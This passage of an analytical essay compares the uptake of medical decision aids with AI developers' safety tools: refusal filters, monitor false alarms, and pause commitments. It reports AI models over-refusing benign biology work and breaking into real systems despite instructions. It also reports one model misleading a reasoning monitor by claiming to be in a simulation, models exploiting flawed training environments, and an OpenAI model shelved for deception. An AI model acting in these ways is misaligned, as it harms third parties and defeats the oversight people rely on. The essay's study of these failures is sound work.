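### Wrongly refused requests

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one harmless request in 2,000, which most users would never notice, but refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of harmless requests concern biology and that all the mistaken refusals fall on them. The safeguard would then refuse 5% of harmless biology requests, and a biologist who sent 20 a day would be refused about once a day.

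*BioFirewall* (2026) gives an idea of how large this burden can be in a specialised field. It counted how often each of three Claude models refused to engage when asked to screen biological sequences, some toxins and some benign.

| Model | Refused on toxins | Refused on benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

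Sonnet 5 refused to assess more than a third of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 was almost as cautious about toxins but much better at telling them from harmless sequences, so a tool can sometimes become more convenient without losing an equal amount of protection. Haiku 4.5 refused no one, but it also let every toxin through. Screening a long series of sequences is an unusual task, and the refusals may come from the models' own training instead of a separate filter. But a refusal interrupts a biologist's work whichever part of the system produces it.

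Users can't skip a filter that runs on the company's servers, so refusals don't reduce its use. But a company that loses customers over refusals has a reason to make the filter less strict, and a count of how many products have filters wouldn't show whether it had done so.

### Slower releases

With MYCIN, a doctor would have spent all the time the tool required before she saw any advice. For an AI developer, the largest loss often comes after a safety tool has been run and depends on what it finds. An evaluation that finds nothing alarming uses some computing power and a little time, but if it finds a dangerous ability, the company may have to hold back a model that was very expensive to train.

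In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. A company that stops while its rivals continue risks losing customers as well as time. The Next Web quotes Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom as saying that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted and how robust it was would depend partly on market pressure.

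This cost gives a company a reason that doctors never had to test less thoroughly or later. OpenAI tested Astra and acted on the results despite it. The cost of the pause is hard to know, because OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

### Engineers' time and the fairness toolkits

AI companies have already had one wave of free tools for checking models. From about 2018, IBM, Microsoft and others published fairness toolkits, software for measuring and reducing differences in how a model treats groups of people. A lender could use one to check whether its model wrongly turns down women more often than men.

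Open-source fairness toolkits were free, but using them took work. Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six toolkits and consulted practitioners for *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, published in 2021. The problems they identified included a steep learning curve and difficulty fitting the toolkits into existing ways of working. In 2022, Wesley Deng and colleagues, who had practitioners think aloud as they tried toolkits, also reported a mismatch between what the software offered and what its users needed.

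Missing data was a more basic obstacle. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, published by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues in 2019, reports interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267 more. Many teams had only partial records, or none, of the sex or race of the people in their data, which most methods for measuring fairness require. MYCIN had a similar problem with laboratory results, although those at least existed on another computer.

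These studies mostly record what practitioners said about their work, not how many used a toolkit regularly. Fairness is also harder to define than some behaviour that safety tools detect, such as an agent accessing the internet against instructions. Even so, the toolkits are a useful precedent for free test software such as Inspect and Petri. A large AI developer can assign a team to connect a tool to its systems once, and every researcher then gets the results without extra effort. At a small downstream developer, the programmer who would have to learn the tool, write suitable tests and read the output is often also the one trying to finish the product.

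## False alarms and the limits of human attention

A doctor or engineer has to spend time checking each alarm, and will probably stop if too few turn out to be right. The share of alarms that are right is the tool's precision, which doctors call positive predictive value. Precision depends on how well the tool separates harmful cases from harmless ones and on how common harmful cases are. When harmful cases are very rare, even an excellent tool raises mostly false alarms.

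### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a dangerous infection. A warning system detects 80% of the infected patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It raises 40 true alarms among the 50 infected patients and 95 false alarms among the other 950. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

Suppose an AI developer runs one million agent sessions, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor is much more accurate than the hospital's. It catches 90% of the harmful sessions and flags only 0.1% of the rest. That produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. At 15 minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 250 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. For half its alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one in 110,000 harmless sessions.

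Ten in a million is an invented figure, but real rates may be similar. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found its model Claude Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single outputs), or fewer than 100 per million. The model was clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%, or fewer than 2 per million. These figures include only what the monitoring caught, so the true rates could be higher.

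Precision also falls as models become safer. If better training makes harmful sessions ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, it still raises about 1,000 false alarms but only about one true alarm. The people who check the alarms may well conclude that the monitor has become useless.

A false alarm is more likely in a long session if the monitor judges each action separately. In one of the Anthropic tests described below, the model first came across a real company's system at its 1,816th action. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of actions, and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 2,000 actions has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm.

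### Adding a second check

The two-stage checks that Anthropic and OpenAI use to save computing power can also remove false alarms. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%. A person can check the remaining alarms in under five hours, but the company catches 81% of the harmful sessions instead of 90%.

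The same calculation is easier to follow with odds. The odds that a session is harmful start at about 1 to 100,000. An alarm from the monitor multiplies them by 0.9/0.001 = 900, and confirmation by the second check multiplies them by 0.9/0.01 = 90. The final odds are 0.81 to 1, which is a probability of about 45%.

Multiplying likelihood ratios in this way is naive Bayes again, so it assumes that the two checks are independent once we know whether the session is harmful. The second check must then be as reliable on sessions the monitor misclassified as on any others. This is often doubtful, because a harmless session that one monitor flags usually has suspicious features, and the second check may flag it for the same features. If the second check kept half the false alarms instead of 1%, precision would be only 1.6%.

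### Drug alerts

Hospitals have long dealt with mostly unhelpful alarms from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts, depending on the study.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged about half of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate.

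More worryingly, clinicians dismissed mostly useful types of alert about as often as mostly useless ones. They overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and the reviewers thought 92% of those overrides were appropriate. They also overrode 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function, but the reviewers thought only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. Clinicians may have stopped reading alerts closely enough to tell the difference, although they may also have disagreed with the advice on kidneys.

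In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues examined what causes alert fatigue among 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But the study found no effect of overall workload, and clinicians did not become less responsive to a new alert over time. This suggests that the number of alerts competing for attention matters more than how busy people are or how long they have had the tool. It also means that adding a good alert to a crowded system makes the existing ones less effective.

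### Two warning systems for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients do better with early antibiotics, so sepsis is a natural target for automatic warnings. Two such warning systems had very different results.

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

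Even a correct alarm is of little use if the doctor already knows the patient has sepsis. Only about one alarm in 38 (183 in total) concerned a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so ignoring an alarm would usually have made no difference.

The second system, TREWS, came from Johns Hopkins University and ran in five hospitals for two years. Katharine Henry, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on its use in *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (2022). TREWS identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and agreed with 38% of those they evaluated.

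A companion study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, also from 2022, found that the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The hospitals did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, so part of the difference may come from more attentive staff or clearer cases. Several of the researchers had helped develop TREWS.

The figures for TREWS and Epic's model aren't strictly comparable, because the 38% is the share of TREWS alerts that clinicians agreed with, while the 12% comes from checking records afterwards. But clinicians kept evaluating TREWS alerts even though they rejected more than half, which shows that people don't need most alarms to be right before they respond. The 45% precision in the monitoring example could therefore be good enough for human reviewers, but 0.9% almost certainly isn't.

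### Flags at AI developers

AI developers can have another AI model do most of the checking, an option that hospitals mostly lacked. OpenAI's automated investigators do this before paging anyone. Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, after searching for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. It scanned about 481 million transcripts (full records of what a model wrote and did) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed.

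The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious. That is one serious run for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken about 77 working years. Most of these flags weren't false alarms in the usual sense, because a transcript can contain a web address for innocent reasons. Still, with so many flags, a person can only be the last step in such a search.

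Checks by other models are not always independent. Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught three of the incidents. They would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. A second monitor that read the same reasoning would probably make the same mistake. Network records would be a more independent check, since they show which computers the model contacted regardless of what it wrote.

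False alarms have also kept Anthropic from using a tool where it would have helped. Anthropic runs classifiers on its public products to block cyberattacks, and they would have stopped all three incidents. But it does not run them in tests of hacking ability because they flag too much. In such a test the model is supposed to attack something, so an ordinary session looks much like a dangerous one. When Anthropic applied the classifiers to the actions in the three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the turns, including many before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic also wants these tests to measure what a model can do without safeguards, which would be a reason to leave out even a precise blocker, but not a monitor that only raises an alarm.

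The closest parallel to drug-alert overrides comes from AI training. Anthropic trains its models on many automatically scored tasks, called environments, some of which have flaws that let a model score well by cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides what to do. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that by spring 2026 problems were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

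In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems during that time. Rarity is a poor explanation for the dismissals when flaws are this common, because nearly half of the flags would be right at the error rates in the hospital example. The dismissals seem more likely to result from the number of flags and disagreement about what counts as a flaw. Anthropic does not say how many correct flags reviewers dismissed, so we can't compare its reviewers' dismissals with the override rates in medicine. In response, it has tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the staff who own the environments to make the flags more precise.

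### Records that nobody read

In Anthropic's most serious incidents of 2026, there was no alarm for people to ignore. The company had stored a record of what the model did, but neither staff nor software had examined it closely enough to raise one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the first three incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April. In each, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was connected by mistake. In the worst case, Claude got into a real company's database and extracted several hundred rows. The malicious package in PyPI ran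 on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

The review found in two days what nobody had noticed for up to three months, so the difficulty of the search can't explain the delay. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Even the July review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these only in August, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could search on that scale, and that even Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August.

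Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents by April. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Like OpenAI, it watched coding work more closely than tests of hacking ability. Sampling is a good way to estimate how common a problem is, but it often misses rare events. A random 1% sample of Anthropic's transcripts would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and a 10% sample about a 52% chance.

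A less serious case took about as long to become known. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police.

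The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed that week in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or accessed data that required a payment or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, which may be one reason nobody outside the company raised the alarm sooner.

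Anthropic no longer relies only on reading records afterwards. In August it introduced a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In later tests, Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the earlier incidents, although the company had built them with those incidents in mind. Blocking also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one now ends a test. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a single false alarm could waste more than a day of work.

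## Felt need, trust and the freedom to ignore advice

In 1972 Roberts and Visconti judged about two-thirds of the antibiotic courses at one American hospital irrational (*The Rational and Irrational Use of Systemic Antimicrobial Drugs*). MYCIN's builders could cite evidence like this to argue that doctors needed help. But *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* distinguishes this "demonstrated" need from a "recognized" one. Most physicians seemed quite satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, and the team doubted physicians would go out of their way to get advice from a program.

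### Doctors who saw no need for help

The MYCIN team reported only an impression of physicians' attitudes, but a later experiment supports it. For *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Ashley Meyer, Velma Payne and colleagues gave 118 physicians two easier and two harder written cases. The physicians got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They had little sense that they needed a diagnostic program for the harder cases, where it could have helped most.

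Builders may also have tried to help with the wrong decision. Wyatt finds it curious that MYCIN's developers chose diagnosis, since many patients already have a diagnosis or need only a specific test to get one. In one study, doctors could search the medical literature online while treating patients, and 41% of their searches were about choosing a treatment, compared with 6% about diagnosis. In trials of decision support, systems that advised on treatment or prevention improved practice in 33 of 45 trials, while diagnostic systems did so in one of five. Five trials is very few, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

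Wyatt's criticism is a little unfair to MYCIN, which did recommend drugs, and fits INTERNIST-1 and Pathfinder better. It can't explain what happened to the Leeds program, because junior doctors were bad at diagnosing abdominal pain, and most of those who answered the team's poll wanted the program more widely available.

Sometimes patients got poor care for reasons other than doctors' decisions. Wyatt describes ACORN, an expert system that advised on patients who came to an emergency room with chest pain. These patients waited too long for proper care, mostly because the cardiac unit was short of beds, so better advice hardly helped.

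### Experiments on trust

A doctor who does want help may still not trust a program. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested how people react to a program's mistakes. In one experiment, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make the same kind of prediction and saw how far off it was each time. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus. About two-thirds of those who hadn't watched the model chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the participants, and people were less willing to rely on it even after seeing it outperform them.

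Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them a second estimate, and let them revise their guess. The second estimate was the same for everyone, but half the participants believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 30% of the way towards the other people's.

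The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People seem to trust an unfamiliar program at first, then judge its errors more harshly than their own. A doctor who uses a program every day will see many errors. In the eight-hospital trial, the Leeds program's leading diagnosis was wrong in about three cases out of ten. Doctors are also probably more like the national security professionals Logg and colleagues tested than like lay people. Those professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

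People are much more willing to use a program when they can adjust its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that a model's estimates of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's estimates unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. In a second experiment, letting participants adjust estimates by only two percentiles raised the share from 47% to 68%. The freedom to ignore advice may therefore increase routine use, even though it lets people reject good advice. ONCOCIN's designers similarly let doctors change its recommended doses.

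These participants were mostly students or online volunteers playing for small bonuses. A doctor also has a reputation to protect, and using a decision aid can damage it. In four experiments reported in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow had people read about a doctor who either did or did not use a computer diagnostic aid. Two experiments had students play the role of patients, one involved 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room, and one involved 131 medical students. Every group rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability. Participants still rated the doctor who used the aid lower when told that a prestigious medical centre had developed it.

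Colleagues can judge a doctor just as harshly. In *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making* (2025), Haiyang Yang, Tinglong Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians to rate a doctor's clinical skill on a seven-point scale. The doctor scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when she used it to check her own decision, and 3.79 when she relied mainly on it. All these studies used written scenarios, and real patients know more about their doctors than one consultation can show. But a doctor who expects this reaction has a reason not to use a program even if she trusts it.

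### Benefits that nobody sees

A good experience could overcome some of this reluctance, but the benefit of avoiding an error is hard to notice. *Diffusion of Preventive Innovations* (2002), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, explains why. A preventive innovation is something people do now to reduce the chance of an unwanted event later, such as fastening a seat belt or getting vaccinated. Rogers had long argued that people adopt an innovation faster if it has a clear advantage over what they already do, fits their values, is simple, can be tried out and produces visible results. The advantage and results of a preventive innovation are hard to see, because people who take the precaution can't tell whether the event would have happened without it.

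A doctor in the eight-hospital trial could hardly have seen the program's benefit in her own patients. Even if the program caused the whole fall in deaths, from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, it prevented only about one death for every 360 patients. More than 250 doctors saw 16,737 patients, an average of at most 67 each. A typical doctor would have had to see more than five times as many before she could expect one fewer death. Even then she wouldn't have known which patient the program had saved, though she did know how long the form took to fill in.

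Safeguards at AI developers have the same problem. If a filter refuses a customer's harmless request, the customer may complain or leave, whereas an attack that never happens produces no evidence that the filter was worth having. Evaluations and monitors have an advantage, because when they find something, staff can read exactly what the model did. Rogers's account therefore predicts that a company will be slowest to adopt protection against events it has never seen. OpenAI's monitoring before July 2026 is consistent with this. It covered coding agents, whose misbehaviour staff already knew about, but not the hacking tests.

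### When the user is a company

Professional pride is less of an obstacle at an AI developer. The staff who use safety tools often built them, and they expect models to misbehave. Staff can also improve a monitor when it fails, whereas the participants in Dietvorst's 2015 study could only use the model or reject it. OpenAI and Anthropic extended and rebuilt their monitors after the monitors missed serious incidents in 2026. Distrust after an error may be more of a problem for small downstream developers, who often can't change the tools they use.

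However, a company's leaders usually decide what happens next, rather than the people who run the safety tool, and those leaders also answer to investors, who may not welcome a product delay. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership "can approve or reject" the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to take away its leaders' power to overrule the group. The institute also says it is unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

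That leaders have this power doesn't show how often they use it against their own experts. A company can also weaken its safety work without rejecting any particular result, for instance by breaking up the team that does it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, so the report is weak evidence either way.

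A company could try to limit its leaders' freedom by committing in advance to act on certain results. Several developers did this from 2023 onwards, and Anthropic went furthest.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and listed the safeguards a model above each threshold would need. Anthropic said it would pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 it released a new version without that commitment.

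Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that it was high. Stronger models were available before slower laboratory studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as protecting a model's weights from the best state-backed hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

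Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds a reason that matters more for evaluations. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. He works there and was defending his own policy, but he had no obvious reason to invent a pressure that makes the company's past assessments look less reliable.

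Doctors rarely faced pressure to reject a program's conclusion, because they lost little by agreeing with it. At an AI developer, the more a rule requires of the company after a bad test result, the more the staff stand to gain from finding that the result isn't bad. Ambiguous tests make that finding easier to reach, because a reasonable person can read the results either way.

A case from early 2026 shows how close these judgements had become. On 10 February, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Otherwise, the policy would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from a model with goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks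 later, the new policy replaced this threshold with a higher one.

The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage even though it judged the model was below the threshold.

Critics and defenders also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the previous policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy keeps all the existing safeguards, but it replaces the strict starting requirements with weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

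Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have alarmed the public far more than a published report that calls the risk unacceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

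The old policy did get some safeguards built. Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the constitutional classifiers largely because the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). The classifiers also needed cooperation from teams with other priorities, who had to build them into products, handle complaints about refusals and decide which customers to exempt. A public goal with leadership's support helped settle the resulting arguments. Anthropic turned on the required protections in May 2025 although it had no proof that its model was dangerous.

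Even then, Anthropic adjusted one of the requirements shortly beforehand. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand, and called this a minor revision. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, suggests that the company presumably couldn't have met the old standard. Karnofsky writes that protection against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, which supports that reading.

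### Disputed rules at other companies

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But some of the exceptions are in the companies' own policies. By 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that its use of the measures in its policy might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

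Other disputes concern rules that were still in force. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had examined.

| Company | Its published rule | What it released | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No release if a model lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | Grok Code Fast 1, a week later, with a score of 71.9% | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |
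| OpenAI | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour (pursuing unintended goals) for models with "High" hacking ability | GPT-5.3-Codex, rated "High", with measures that might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous and covered only models that could also work alone for long periods |
| Google | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | An updated Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | Tests of the earlier model still applied; the company later said that it had run more |

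The xAI case is the easiest to judge because the rule set a numerical limit and the model far exceeded it. The OpenAI case depends on how one reads a sentence, and OpenAI said it had no robust way to test whether the model could work alone for long periods. The Google case depends on evaluations that outsiders had not seen.

In the xAI and OpenAI cases, staff ran a test and got a result, and the company then decided that the result didn't require the action the rule seemed to call for. This resembles a doctor overriding a drug alert. Researchers can check a sample of doctors' overrides afterwards, but Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle disputes like OpenAI's before a model's release.

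### Results that held up a release

The clearest case of a company accepting an unwelcome result came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking first.

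NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay and attributes it to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. On 17 November, OpenAI published its safety documentation for the next model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on deception. If that model replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision delayed OpenAI's next release by about two and a half to seven weeks, depending on the planned date in October.

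A company determined to ignore its safety staff would have released the model, but OpenAI made its decision under unusual scrutiny. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model that its own researchers considered deceptive would have been very hard to defend that week. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without such scrutiny.

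Anthropic turned on its biological safeguards in May 2025 even though no recent accident had forced it to act, and it describes the cost to the company as reasonable. OpenAI's delay was also fairly short. The commitment that Anthropic dropped could have been far more burdensome, since Karnofsky thought that meeting the higher security standards might require a pause of several years. So companies seem willing to act on a bad result when doing so takes weeks or a modest amount of computing power, and much less willing when it would put them far behind their rivals. The xAI release doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since holding back one coding model would probably not have put the company far behind.

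The public cases may also give too favourable a picture. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons has to explain the missing product and may get some credit for its caution. If leaders overrule their safety staff and nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never hear about it.

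## Whether explanations make people use a tool

MYCIN's builders believed that doctors had rejected earlier statistical programs largely because those programs could not explain their advice. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they admit that this was an intuition, which only a controlled study in a clinic could have tested, but they still made explanation a major part of the project. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, explanation had begun as a debugging aid. Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code, and the team then realised that an English translation might help doctors.

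### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify one, then tried to establish each rule's conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor. It stored these goals as a tree, along with the rules it had tried for each one. The WHY command moved up the tree towards the final goal, and the HOW command moved down towards the evidence.

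*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, a rule gives evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displays the next rule up, which uses the category to identify the organism. The user can also type HOW to see where a finding came from. The program cites another rule for the use of oxygen, while for the stain it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

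These answers were faithful, because the program displayed the rules it had actually used. William Clancey discovered how little they explained when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug collects in developing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth. MYCIN could not give this reason, because the rule contained only the age and the prohibition.

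MYCIN also could not justify the order of its questions. A doctor who considers bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis may well have a reason, but MYCIN tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them.

Clancey's criticism is hard to remedy. A causal explanation can always be broken into smaller steps, and how many a reader needs depends on what she already knows. Doctors often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. Clancey wrote a program that connected the rules for bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. It could explain, for example, that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. MYCIN had no such account to draw on, and Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) add that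 it did not adapt its explanations to the person asking. Wyatt later judged MYCIN's explanations inadequate for most purposes except helping builders find faults in the program.

### Explaining a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network has no chain of rules to show as an explanation. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) notes that the reasoning of these networks is harder to explain than the reasoning of programs that try to imitate people. Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, distinguish explanations of the model, its reasoning, the evidence and the decision. Their example is a small network, originally from Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, about a patient who is short of breath and may have bronchitis, lung cancer or tuberculosis.

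An explanation of the model can show the doctor the graph and its probabilities, while an explanation of the reasoning describes how each finding changed the result. For example, if the doctor learns that the patient has either tuberculosis or cancer, both become more likely. If she then confirms tuberculosis, cancer becomes less likely again, because tuberculosis already accounts for the earlier finding.

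An explanation of the evidence is a story that accounts for the findings. The most probable complete story is that the patient smokes and has bronchitis, but it must also specify everything else in the network, including the X-ray result and whether the patient has recently been to Asia. A shorter story comes from choosing the explanation with the highest value of

P(findings | explanation) / P(findings | explanation is false)

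For shortness of breath, bronchitis alone scores 6.1 and the next-best explanation about 2.0. An explanation of the decision is more practical because it covers whether any information the doctor still lacks would probably change what she does.

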